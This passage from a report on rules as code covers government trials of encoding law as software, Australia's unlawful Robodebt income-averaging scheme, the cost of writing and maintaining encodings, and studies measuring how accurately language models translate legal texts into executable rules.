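One aim was to test whether people can draft a law as text and code at the same time. The team used two existing laws, which made the test weak because Parliament had already settled what they should do. The team concluded that joint drafting ensures consistency and gets services to the public much faster, but the three-week project was too short to measure either effect. The team acknowledged that it had explored its ideas only at a "relatively shallow level".

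Its observations about old rules are better supported, because several contributors had spent years turning law into software. They noted that agencies apply some unpublished rules that exist only because of the limits of their old computer systems. An encoder who works from the statute alone will miss rules like these, such as the odd rounding rule in the French income tax.

The business ministry then ran an online forum from September 2018 to June 2020, preserved in MBIE's *Archived Loomio Forum Discussions*. Contributors often disagreed about whether a problem lay in the law or in the code. One hoped that encoding would expose clashes between statutes and gave the example of a device that heats tobacco without burning it. The smoke-free law required its packaging to warn about the harms of smoked tobacco, while another law prohibited misleading statements. A second contributor replied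 that the laws did not contradict each other but simply meant nobody could sell the device, and that legislators might be happy with that.

Another contributor reported that French developers had found endless loops in legislation. The reply was that the fault might be in the coding, and that some people who encode laws have taken on too much. A developer then described a French housing benefit that depends on past income, which includes the benefit itself, so calculating one month's benefit requires calculating the month before, and so on. The program needed some cut-off, and the developers, not the legislature, set it at three months.

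### Australian services and prototypes

GovCMS's *Introducing Rules as Code* describes New South Wales's community gaming check, which the public uses for activities such as raffles and trade promotions. An organiser answers a series of questions and immediately learns whether the event needs a permit under the Community Gaming Act 2018 and the Community Gaming Regulation 2020.

These rules suit encoding well, because most of the answers are facts that the organiser knows, such as the value of the prizes. But a wrong "no permit needed" could lead the organiser to run an unlawful raffle. GovCMS gives no figures for how often the check agrees with the regulator. The regulator could produce them by running its past decisions through the software.

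The federal government has got less far. GovCMS ran a 12-month pilot with 12 agencies that produced 14 experimental projects, including entitlement calculators and eligibility and compliance checkers. By June 2025 the trial was over and GovCMS was in the early stages of moving to production. Agencies could still pay for a "sandpit", in which GovCMS and a company called Salsa Digital help them encode a small set of rules as a working prototype. The agency then has to turn the prototype into a service. GovCMS does not report how many of the 14 projects became services.

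### Canada's Blawx trials

The Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal officials, has experimented with rules as code since 2019. It first asked mixed teams to encode existing laws in OpenFisca. According to *New Techniques for Building and Using Legal Encodings in the Drafting Room*, a project description on the OECD's website, the teams struggled to interpret the laws and to understand each other. They also found it very hard to capture the whole meaning of a law in a language like OpenFisca, where the programmer spells out the steps of a calculation.

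The School turned to Blawx, a tool that lets non-programmers build rules from visual blocks. Blawx answers questions about a case, explains its answers, and can reason about hypothetical cases. The main trial concerned a proposed regulation on what counts as salary for federal pensions. The rules were complicated because they had to work across different collective agreements and payment codes. A lawyer turned developer wrote the first encodings, and a pensions expert from the Treasury Board Secretariat wrote the later ones.

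Officials used the code to decide whether they needed a regulation at all, and then to compare proposed wordings. They found ambiguities and gaps to raise with the legal drafters, as well as faults in Blawx. When the software gave a surprising answer, the team had to work out whether the cause was a problem in the policy or a bug in the tool.

By July 2024 the team had finished the policy stage and planned to test the encodings with the drafters next. Blawx was still a prototype. The School was considering publishing the code for consultation alongside the official English and French texts, but only as a trustworthy interpretation without equal legal status.

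### Denmark and the Dutch tax administration

Since 2018, Denmark's government has expected ministries to write new legislation in a form that is easy to administer digitally, with simple rules and objective criteria where possible. This can remove ambiguity before anybody writes code, but it produces no code for outsiders to run. The Jersey drafters, by contrast, leave discretion in the law and treat it as an input.

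Specialists at the Dutch tax administration write its rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that software can turn into running code. Tax experts can read the rules without learning to program, which addresses a problem the French authority had with M. But outsiders gain little from this unless they can also run the rules.

### Four versions of the same food-aid rules

In the United States, several organisations have separately encoded the rules of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal government sets the basic rules and states can vary them. Digital Government Hub's *Exploring Rules Communication* (2023) compares four of these encodings:

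- the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Policy Rules Database, written in R
- ACCESS NYC, New York City's screening tool, which uses a commercial-style rules engine called Drools
- a prototype by 18F, a technology team within the federal government
- PolicyEngine, a tax and benefits model built on OpenFisca

A household's gross monthly income must usually be below 130% of the federal poverty level, but this test does not apply to households with elderly or disabled members. PolicyEngine checks for such members as part of its calculation, while the 18F prototype determines whether to run the test. The two programs use different logic but give the same result, a pattern that the Australian copyright study could not rule out.

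The screening questions also differ. ACCESS NYC's income question covers money from jobs, alimony, investments or gifts. The equivalent question in the 18F prototype covers income from jobs and self-employment, and PolicyEngine's covers wages and salaries. A woman who earns $1,500 a month and receives $400 in alimony would enter $1,900 under the first question and $1,500 under the other two. The other tools may ask about alimony separately, but if one did not, it would apply a correctly encoded income limit to the wrong amount.

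With a second rule, the tools depart from the text. In New York, a household qualifies automatically if all its members "receive or are authorized to receive" certain cash benefits. Instead of relying only on whether people report receiving these benefits, the tools all calculate whether the household would be eligible for them and treat that as enough. But a family that could get cash assistance and has never applied for it neither receives it nor is authorized to receive it. Read literally, the rule does not cover this family, but the tools could pass it under that rule anyway. The family may well qualify under the ordinary tests.

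These differences matter less for a screening tool than for an official decision, because the state still decides each application. Digital Government Hub calls its comparison "cursory" and recommends a fuller audit that would include the states' own software. Such an audit would be difficult because no state or territory had published its rules as open code, and no organisation claimed to have a complete and accurate database of the rules.

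The 18F prototype ended in 2020, and the federal government closed 18F itself in 2025. SNAP Screener, an unofficial calculator, reuses the prototype's framework and extends it to every state. The Georgetown University researchers who wrote the comparison later helped organise trials called Policy2Code, which tested whether language models could translate policy rules into code.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

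Australia's Robodebt scheme ran on encoded rules, although it was not a rules-as-code project. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, which recipients report to Centrelink, the department's benefits service. The department compared these reports with tax records of what employers had paid each person over the year.

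According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the method spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked them to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they could not.

Suppose Maya does casual work for a shop that lists her as an employee all year. She earns $26,000 between July and December, or $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The shop then has no shifts for her, so she claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports earning nothing. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200.

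Dividing $26,000 by 26 gives $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work:

| | Each fortnight, July to December | Each fortnight, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | | $200 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the alleged debt is $5,200, though Maya owes nothing. The early version of the system also automatically added a 10% recovery fee if a person did not respond, which would raise the total to $5,720.

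Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Averaging makes a student who works full time in the holidays look like someone who works a little all year.

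### What automation changed

The department was comparing its records with tax data long before Robodebt. Glenn reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that the department used to find about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigate the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could average the annual income figure only after every other way of finding the person's actual income had failed.

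The new system made that last resort the default. The department stopped asking employers for evidence and left recipients to find it, sometimes for jobs they had held six years before. It expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. A paper from the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against government agencies, identifies the new system as a change in how the department established facts and in the quality of information it would accept.

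For example, a woman whom Glenn calls Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved house, claimed benefits and told Centrelink that she had stopped working. Her employer's tax data covered the whole year, so the system spread her pay over all of it and produced a debt of $5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and an employment contract, but could not get payslips because the business had changed owners several times. A compliance officer then wrongly decided that she had worked the full year, and a debt collector demanded immediate payment. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

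Human review did not reliably correct the error. The officer looked at the same tax record as the software and reached the same conclusion.

### A review that approved the rules

Richard Glenn was Australia's acting Ombudsman when he examined the system in early 2017. His staff met the department's officials and studied the business rules behind the software. He reported that he was "satisfied the debts raised by the OCI are accurate", based on the information the department had when it made each decision. (OCI, or Online Compliance Intervention, was the system's official name.)

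That finding was right about the software but badly misleading about the law. The designers had specified that the system use averaged income whenever a person did not supply fortnightly figures, and it did. A tester who compared Maya's result with the specification would have calculated $1,000 a fortnight too. A solver could have proved that the software followed the specification in every case. The fault was in the specification, which replaced "income earned in this fortnight" with a 26th of annual income. An auditor who checks an AI agent against an encoding that the agent's owner supplied can make the same mistake.

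Someone who knew the Social Security Act could have exposed the fault with a different kind of test, by writing out Maya's case, working out from the Act that she owed nothing and comparing this with the software's answer. Glenn came close to asking for this when he noted that the department had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample. He also recommended a full evaluation before any expansion. The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, but resumed it after his report and ran it until 2019.

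Glenn also lacked important information. In 2014, government lawyers had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation, and that another had intentionally misled officials helping to prepare the original cabinet proposal in 2015. The proposal that ministers approved did not mention averaging or the legal problem with it.

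Some of the people responsible did not need a test to discover the problem, because they already had legal advice that cast doubt on the rule. Public rules and test results would mainly have helped outsiders, who could have used them to force an answer sooner.

### The courts and the Royal Commission

In November 2019, the Federal Court ruled on the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, after the government had conceded that the debt was unlawful. According to The Canberra Times, the court's orders stated that the department had "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned her annual income equally across the fortnights. Information Age reports that the court called the conclusion that she owed money "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

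The orders covered a single debt. According to Level 27 Chambers, a group of barristers, the court approved a A$112 million settlement in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* in 2021 and declared more generally that debts based solely on averaged tax data were invalid, subject to certain circumstances.

A royal commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. According to a summary of its report, the commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Act's rules for calculating income. The department had no evidence of what people earned in particular fortnights, and the Act did not allow the formula it used instead.

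Under the robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, which brought the total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people had registered claims. Services Australia expects the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

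The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. Publication alone would not be enough, since the Ombudsman had seen the business rules and still approved them, so the experts would have to compare the rules with the statute. Critics did not need the code to suggest, by the end of 2016, that income averaging might be unlawful, but they had no way to make the department respond.

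The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better and have some untested potential to guard against systemic harm, but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### Colorado's question about beggars

Colorado's benefits software added a condition that was not in the law, rather than distorting an existing one as Robodebt did. Escher and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal research, report that the software asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appears in no legal text or supporting administrative material.

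Testing a few typical households might never reveal such an addition, because most applicants would answer no. Tracing each question back to a provision would catch it immediately. Catala's layout makes this easy, since a question about beggars would have no paragraph of law above it. But tracing would have missed Robodebt, because a programmer could place the averaging formula under the section on fortnightly income, where it would seem to belong.

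Escher and colleagues also report that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids. The agency then receives software that nobody has checked against the law, and applicants discover the errors when they lose a benefit.

### What projects can show about themselves

Robodebt had a pilot too. The department tried the new method on about 2,600 people in 2015, and by its own measures the pilot went well. Glenn reports that almost 70% of the reviews produced a debt, averaging A$2,546. Half the people who got in touch chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures, and appeals were less common than usual.

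None of these numbers measures whether the debts were correct. An overcharging system would also produce a high rate of debts. People may have accepted the tax figures because the annual total was right, without realising that the department would average it. That later happened to a security guard, whose debt of A$3,777 fell to zero once he provided more details. By the time of the pilot report, reviewers had decided eight appeals, varying five debts and setting aside two. The department attributed most of these changes to slight miscalculations. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and people with wrong debts are more likely to appeal, but seven changes out of eight was a good reason to check a random sample.

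The New Zealand, Canadian and federal Australian trials did not control anyone's money, so their mistakes would have done far less harm. Their reports are still useful evidence of what a team can build and what it found difficult. A claim that encoding revealed an ambiguity is fairly easy to support, because one real example is enough. The Canadian team found several such examples, and nothing in its account suggests that it exaggerated.

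A team's own account is much weaker evidence that its encoding is correct, because the team checks the code against its own reading of the rules. The account also cannot show that encoding finds more problems than careful drafting does. The Canadian pension trial could have tested this by giving the same proposal to a second group of experts working only on paper and comparing the number of problems each group found.

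## The cost of writing and maintaining an encoding

A three-week trial cannot show how much time and money it takes to encode a whole law or to keep the encoding correct for twenty years. The best data on writing an encoding come from an experiment that timed people as they translated Italian law into defeasible deontic logic. Data on maintenance are scattered, and the most concrete are software contractors' bills to American states.

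### Timing people as they encode

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, recruited 23 jurists and seven people without legal training. They taught them the basics of the logic at a workshop and gave them a trial task. Only 14 of the 30 completed it accurately enough to continue.

Each of the 14 participants encoded the same seven texts from Italian criminal and private law. The texts ranged from 673 to 2,344 characters and totaled less than six pages. Three jurists had graded each text's depth, meaning how far it is below the constitution in the chain of legal references. Participants rated their own knowledge of each topic.

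Encoding took 3.99 seconds per character on average, or about two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. Times ranged from 1.8 to 5.91 seconds per character, or 54 minutes to just under three hours a page. The paper gives the slowest time as 3 hours 57 minutes, which does not match its per-character rate. These times include a round in which participants exchanged drafts and corrected them.

To measure errors, the researchers also had participants encode short stories, and a program worked out the legal consequences. In one story, Mario poisons his brother Alberto with arsenic after years of abuse, and the expected result is life imprisonment. The average error rate was 6%.

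That figure is probably too low for ordinary work. The researchers had already excluded the 16 people who struggled, and they acknowledge that having the same people encode the laws and the stories reduced inconsistencies. The right answer was also open to argument. In Mario's case, Cristani and colleagues report that one expert considered the abuse a provocation that should count in his favour. One encoding contained a rule that buying arsenic and poisoning Alberto amounts to premeditation, although a court would have to decide whether it does.

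The paper's abstract describes a model that predicts encoding time from legal knowledge, familiarity with coding, text length and depth of reference. The forecast that the researchers actually use has only one of these factors:

*hours = 4 × number of characters ÷ 3,600*

The researchers give no coefficients for the other three variables, and no separate results for familiarity with coding. Self-rated legal knowledge had a correlation of −0.29 with time per character, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Depth had almost the same correlation, so participants encoded deeper texts slightly faster. The researchers attribute this to deeper texts being harder, but harder texts should take longer. They conclude that individuals differ too much to forecast the time for a single provision, and that the average is useful only for large amounts of text and many coders.

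### From pages per day to a whole tax code

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) relays an anecdotal estimate that a proficient coder encodes four to five pages a day, with a very high rate of burnout. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) repeat the figure in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* and cite the timing experiment as confirmation.

Two hours a page gives four pages in an eight-hour day, but Guido Governatori co-wrote both the paper by Horner and colleagues and the timing experiment, so the experiment does not independently confirm that rate. The experiment also timed people who had just learned the logic, on short extracts that did not have to fit into a larger program. Fariba Sadri spent two months on 50 pages of the British Nationality Act, which is little more than one page per working day.

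At four to five pages a day, one coder would need 700 to 875 working days, or three to four years, to encode the roughly 3,500 pages of the French Tax Code. Based on time per character, that estimate would double if the Code's pages hold twice as many characters as those in the experiment.

This would only produce a first draft. Cristani and colleagues estimated the full effort for the Italian Criminal Code, which has 832 articles:

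| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Encode the code's 435,939 characters | 485 |
| Find real cases to test it with | 485 |
| Encode those cases | 1,455 |
| Run the tests | 388 |
| Total | 2,813 |

Writing the rules is 17% of the total. The other numbers are rough because they rest on experts' guesses about how long the test cases would be. If the same proportions held for the French Tax Code, 700 to 875 days of writing rules would imply a total of about 4,100 to 5,100 days, or around 20 years of one person's work.

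Even the longer estimate leaves out reading the court decisions an encoder needs to predict what a court would do. It also leaves out a lawyer's review of the finished code and the time coders need to reconcile their work. Cristani and colleagues expect reconciliation to take a very long time but could not estimate how much.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* reports an experiment in which two groups of four law students in Dhaka encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act using fixed patterns for naming atoms. While the researchers monitored them, the two groups' rules were 87% alike as written and 97% alike after the researchers matched terms with the same meaning. When the groups moved to other sections without monitoring, the figures fell to 18% and 38%. The sections differed, so monitoring may not explain the whole drop, and the monitors may have steered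 both groups towards the same answers. Still, the results suggest that a team dividing up a large statute would need to pay for continuous supervision.

### What one amendment involves

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples lowers its refund limit from $200 to $150 for purchases made from 1 July. Somebody has to find every rule the change affects, such as the limit itself and the agent's duty to report a forbidden refund. In a statute, citations between provisions help with this. *Bundesrecht* (2026) describes software and data that turn citations in German federal law into links, which can show which provisions to review when a much-cited law changes. But links show only the connections stated in the text, and two rules in an encoding can share an atom even if neither provision cites the other.

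The encoder can't just replace 200 with 150, because a customer who bought something in June may ask for a refund in August. The encoding has to keep the old rule and its dates. Rules Foundation's *RAC (Rules as Code)*, an open-source language for tax and benefit rules, gives each value a starting date, such as a rate of 0.20 from 1 January 2024. The user chooses the date for which to run the rules. An amendment adds a line and leaves the old one in place.

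Choosing the right date can be difficult. The US tax authority publishes each year's amounts the previous autumn, so a program that always used the newest document would apply them too early. Bae found that using the previous year's law changes the tax by 1% or more on half of the American returns he tested. In Korea, the government raised the size limits for small and medium enterprises on 1 September 2025, but a company's status for one period depends on facts from the period before. None of the 44 companies that Bae found between the old and new limits changed status in its report for that year, so a program that switched to the new limits on 1 September would have been wrong about them.

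Next, someone re-runs the tests. The correct result for an unapproved $180 refund used to be payment but is now refusal if the purchase was in July, so someone has to separate expected failures from real mistakes. New tests need correct answers, which for tax means paying an expert to work out each return. Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, avoid part of this cost by comparing pairs of taxpayers. For example, a blind person should never get a smaller tax benefit than someone who is identical except for being sighted. Testing tens of thousands of random pairs exposed faults in OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program, including some introduced in the update from the 2020 version to the 2021 version. These tests need updating too, since one contains an income limit of $56,844 that applied to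 a particular year.

Then a lawyer, or whoever is responsible for the policy, has to approve the new version. A solver can shorten this review by listing every case that the old and new encodings decide differently. For the shop, these should be unapproved refunds between $150 and $200 on purchases made on or after 1 July, and any other difference is a mistake. The reviewer still has to settle points that the amendment doesn't mention, such as whether an item exchanged in July counts as a new purchase.

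A law's meaning sometimes changes without any change to its text. Korea's Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that an old supplementary provision of a tax act had survived a complete revision of the act. In 2012 the Constitutional Court held that reading unconstitutional. An encoding based on the 2008 ruling would have become wrong that day, and software that checks statutes for amendments would not have detected the change. Someone also has to read new judgments for as long as the encoding is in use.

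A large system needs updating for as long as it is in use. Merigoux and colleagues report that the French tax authority had to update both its M rules and the C code around them every year, and that the ageing language made each update harder.

### Paying many times for the same rules

Every organisation with its own software translates policy into code separately. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code* describes this in American benefits programmes, where teams also repeat the translation whenever the policy changes.

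A recent federal law shows what this costs. It requires many people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, to work, volunteer or study for 80 hours a month, and tightens food assistance. Documents obtained for *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) show what states expect to pay contractors for the changes. In Wisconsin, the consulting firm Deloitte estimated $6 million for the Medicaid work rules and $4.2 million for food assistance. Iowa expected to pay $20.3 million and Vermont $1.8 million. The federal government pays most of these bills.

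These prices cover changes to whole systems, so they overstate the cost of encoding the rules. Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026) reports that the money also goes to tools for verifying what applicants say. States would have to pay for those tools even if they shared one encoding.

States buy eligibility systems separately, even from the same company. Route Fifty's *Florida's Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid* (2024) reports that 25 states had awarded Deloitte contracts for these systems, worth at least $6 billion in total. Mistakes are also expensive. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) found that some took years to fix while people risked losing health care and food. *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan,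 2026) reports that in October 2026, senators who had spent a year investigating these companies urged the federal government to impose stricter rules on them.

In *Envisioning a Federal Rules as Code Approach to Public Benefits Eligibility*, Kennan (2022) proposes that federal officials and developers write one official encoding and that each state add its own requirements to it in the same format. The federal health department had already recommended, after the 2010 health care law, that the federal government keep a repository of eligibility rules for developers and the public.

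Whether sharing saves money depends mostly on how much each state has to adapt. Suppose an amendment takes 100 coder-days to encode and test, so 50 states working separately spend 5,000 days. If a federal team spends 500 days on a careful version and each state needs 30 more to adapt it, the total is 2,000. If each state needs 90, the total is 5,000 again.

Comparing separate encodings can reveal errors, but two independent teams are enough for that. In the example, a second federal team would add 500 days, and the total would still be half of what the states spend separately.

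### Whether language models make updates cheaper

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on updating US tax software. The models wrote three calculations for 2021, and in one version of the task they also received working code for 2020. With the old code, the accuracy of GPT-3.5's top-ranked programs rose from at most 2% to between 21% and 100%, depending on the calculation. GPT-4 improved much less, from 43–100% to 48–100%. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these scores are out of date, but an existing encoding probably still makes the next one easier to write.

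The experiment also showed why someone has to run the updated code. A program that matched tax rates to the wrong incomes scored 0.972 for similarity to the reference material, while a correct one scored 0.977. A reviewer who only skimmed the faulty code could easily approve it.

Other steps have had mixed results. Bae cites a 2025 study by Prior and colleagues in which language models merged amendments into German statutes and produced exactly the right text in only half of the single steps. A model did better at maintaining rules for AI coding agents in *TellOnce* (2026). When a user corrected the agent, the model had to decide whether to add a rule or change an existing one. It chose the correct type of update in 15 of 16 cases, and in 13 it also identified the right existing rule. Enlarging the collection from two rules to 497 made little difference. With only 16 cases, the true success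 rate for choosing the type of update could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. Most errors arose where several rules were closely related, as they often are in statutes.

Horner and colleagues also noticed that their models sometimes gave different encodings of the same text, even with settings meant to make the output repeatable. An agency that regenerated its whole encoding after each amendment could therefore change rules that the amendment didn't touch. It would be safer to have the model edit only the affected rules and then use a solver to confirm that the others give the same results as before.

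None of these studies measured how much time a model saves people when they update an encoding. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software (2025)* warns that frequent changes in tax law raise the risk of errors, but its system writes software for a single tax year. Horner and colleagues report that a language-processing tool that predates large language models produced reasonable drafts but did not significantly reduce the time needed for a complete working encoding.

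If a model wrote all the rules with no human work, the total in the Italian estimate would fall from 2,813 hours to about 2,230, or by a fifth. To save much more, the model would also have to find and encode the test cases. It could probably do much of that work, but someone who knows the law has to supply the expected result of each case. If the model misreads a provision and bases the expected results on that misreading, the encoding will pass every test even though it is wrong.

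## Tests of language models that write encodings

*Autoformalisation* means having a language model write the encoding from the natural-language text. The alternative is to have a model judge each case directly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models fail on chains of exceptions when they judge cases directly, so its system has a model write the rules and a solver apply them. People can also inspect and correct written rules before anyone relies on them. To do so, they need to know whether the rules match the text, and the usual ways of measuring this can all mislead.

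### From a clause to tested rules

The pipeline usually has five steps:

1. Split the text into short passages.
2. List the atoms in each passage.
3. Write rules that connect the atoms.
4. Run the rules on test cases.
5. Have an expert correct the result.

Horner and colleagues tested the first three steps on complaint-handling rules from Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. Single articles of the code run to four or five pages, so they first had a model, DeepSeek-R1, cut the text into passages short enough to encode without overlooking details. One passage lets a supplier close a complaint only with the customer's consent, or after complying with clause (c), (d) or (e). In simplified form, the rules should include:

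- complaint ⇒ O(not close)
- complaint, consent ⇒ P(close)
- complaint, complied with (c) ⇒ P(close)

Clauses (d) and (e) each need a rule like the last one. Horner and colleagues show a draft with all four permissions but without the prohibition. Under that draft, nothing stops a supplier from closing a complaint without consent, so the passage has no effect.

A single test case in step 4 would expose this if it described a complaint without consent or compliance and gave "forbidden" as the expected result. A second case, in which the customer consents, would show that the rules also need a priority, because the prohibition and the permission both apply. Horner and colleagues left priorities out of their test because few occurred in their text.

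### Typical errors

Models often give the same atom several names. The expert encoding of the telecoms code used one atom for complaints that the supplier can resolve within 15 days, but most of the models used different names in different passages, such as "resolve in 15 days", "resolved by 15 days" and "cannot resolve in 15 days". A program treats these related names as unconnected, so a fact entered under one does not trigger the rules that use another.

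Cross-references fail for the same reason. The models created a suitable atom for "complied with (c)", but the rules they wrote for clause (c) never made that atom true, so the permission to close a complaint on that ground could never apply. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of all the atoms they had already used, the models reused more of them, but often in passages where they did not belong.

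Lost conditions and exceptions are harder to notice, because the remaining rule still looks sensible. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* describes an attempt to encode Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, with a customised version of ChatGPT-5. Consent is one of the grounds the article gives on which an organisation may process personal data. Under Article 7, anyone deciding whether consent was freely given must consider, "inter alia" (among other things), whether a service depended on the person agreeing to unnecessary processing. The model dropped "inter alia" and wrote that consent is never free when a service depends on it in this way, which turned one factor for a judge to weigh into the whole test.

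Models also add conditions. In the same experiment, the model added the phrase "without an EU legal mandate", which is not in the relevant article, to a rule about legal obligations from outside the EU. One draft of the telecoms code let a supplier close a complaint once it had told the customer about the resolution, although the passage does not allow this. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models' encodings of legal texts introduce axioms absent from the source.

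### Similarity to an expert's encoding

Researchers most often measure fidelity by comparing the model's rules with an expert's. Horner and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They counted 52 rules in the expert encoding of their test passages. The best set-ups matched 36 of these (69%) in both conditions and conclusion. o3 matched 36 but wrote 57 rules, so 21 had no full match.

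Some of those 21 were probably correct. The telecoms code requires a supplier to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframes *or* asks for urgent treatment. The expert encoded only the first condition, and some models encoded both and lost points for the second. Models also lost points for validly splitting a rule, because the scoring paired each expert rule with at most one model rule. For one passage, the expert wrote three rules and the models typically wrote six.

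A similarity score therefore reflects the expert's omissions and style as well as the model's errors. When trained people independently encoded the same Australian copyright sections, their encodings matched on fewer than 40% of rules even after cleaning, so 69% might be close to what a second expert would get. Horner and colleagues did not test this by having a second expert encode the telecoms passages. They acknowledge that only a court can give the authentic reading, and only for provisions that reach it in a dispute.

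A translation can also score high on similarity when few of its paragraphs are completely correct. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) had GPT-4o translate American state data breach laws into Python. One of them had already translated all 332 paragraphs by hand, at about five minutes each, and they used 182 of these as the test. Each paragraph had to pass a series of checks, such as whether the model had identified the right conditions and the right type of rule. GPT-4o passed 89.4% of the checks on content, but only 40% of paragraphs passed every check on the first attempt. With three attempts each, 62% had at least one fully correct version.

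GPT-4o's errors were concentrated in the parts that matter most. It captured 93% of defined terms but only 37.5% of exemptions, and it often got the relationship between provisions wrong, such as which rule is an exception to which. The checks required nearly the same words as the reference, so some failures may have been harmless differences in phrasing.

The Python in this study runs, but it doesn't decide cases. For example, Maryland lets a company delay telling customers about a breach if the police determine that the notice would impede an investigation. The program stores this rule as an object labelled "permission", with the condition attached as text. Running the program confirms that the object is well formed. To find out whether it could delay, a company would still need someone to write the condition as atoms and rules.

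### Agreement of verdicts on test cases

A more direct measure is to run the language model's encoding and a trusted one on the same cases and compare the verdicts. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, did this with a Dutch government website where people check whether they need a permit for, say, an alarm system. The site uses decision models, which are linked tables of if-then rules. For each of 95 decision models, Graus gave GPT-5.1 the underlying legal articles and had it write its own version five times.

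In some runs, GPT-5.1 also received a list of the questions in the official version and the answers that version can produce. This made the structure of GPT-5.1's versions 37% to 54% more similar to the official ones. Graus suggests that legal experts supply such lists and models write the logic. But the lists in the experiment came from the official solution. An expert starting from the law alone would first have to work out which questions matter, which is much of the work of choosing atoms.

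Graus could run every combination of answers, 13,080 in total, for 58 of the decision models. On average, the verdicts matched the official ones 51% to 53% of the time. Agreement was about 60% for the 34 models that give a yes or no on whether an application meets the submission requirements, where random guessing would achieve 50%. It was 40% to 43% for the other 24, which decide, for example, whether someone needs a permit.

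These results partly understate what the model could do. Graus had turned off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning. Seventeen of the 24 permit models also contained a placeholder that is always false, which comes from the official software and which no one could infer from the law. Without those 17, agreement rose to 57%. But the test left out 37 decision models, including those with too many possible inputs to try exhaustively, and those were probably harder to reproduce.

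The experiment also showed that structural similarity poorly predicts whether two encodings give the same verdicts. GPT-5.1's version of the rules on reporting wind turbine noise had a structural similarity of 0.85 to the official one, where 1 means identical, but gave the same verdict in only 30% of cases. Its version of the alarm rules scored 0.37, yet gave the same verdict every time. The official alarm model contains four questions, two of which can never change the result, and GPT-5.1 left those two unconnected.

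Verdict agreement also has weaknesses. Graus's test weights every combination of answers equally, including combinations that may never occur, so an encoding could score 95% and still fail on the most common type of application. The test also treats the official verdict as correct. This limitation is common, since Bae found no earlier test that graded an encoding against independent records of real outcomes across several versions of a law.

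GPT-5.1 matched every official verdict for 19 of the 58 decision models in at least one of its five attempts. Graus could identify the successful attempts because he had the official verdicts. An agency encoding a new law would have none to compare against, so it could not tell which of five different programs to keep. The same problem applies to the paragraphs that GPT-4o got right within three attempts.

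A model can use reliable answers, where they exist, to repair its code. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a system that writes programs from American tax forms and their instructions. Sample tax returns show the correct value in every box, including the final tax, so when a program gets a box wrong, the system has the model rewrite only the function that fills it.

This method depends on conditions that most policies lack. The tax authority has already interpreted the statute in its instructions for ordinary taxpayers, and every intermediate step has a known correct value. A company that encodes its refund policy would have to write out the correct result of each case itself.

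### Agreement between several generated encodings

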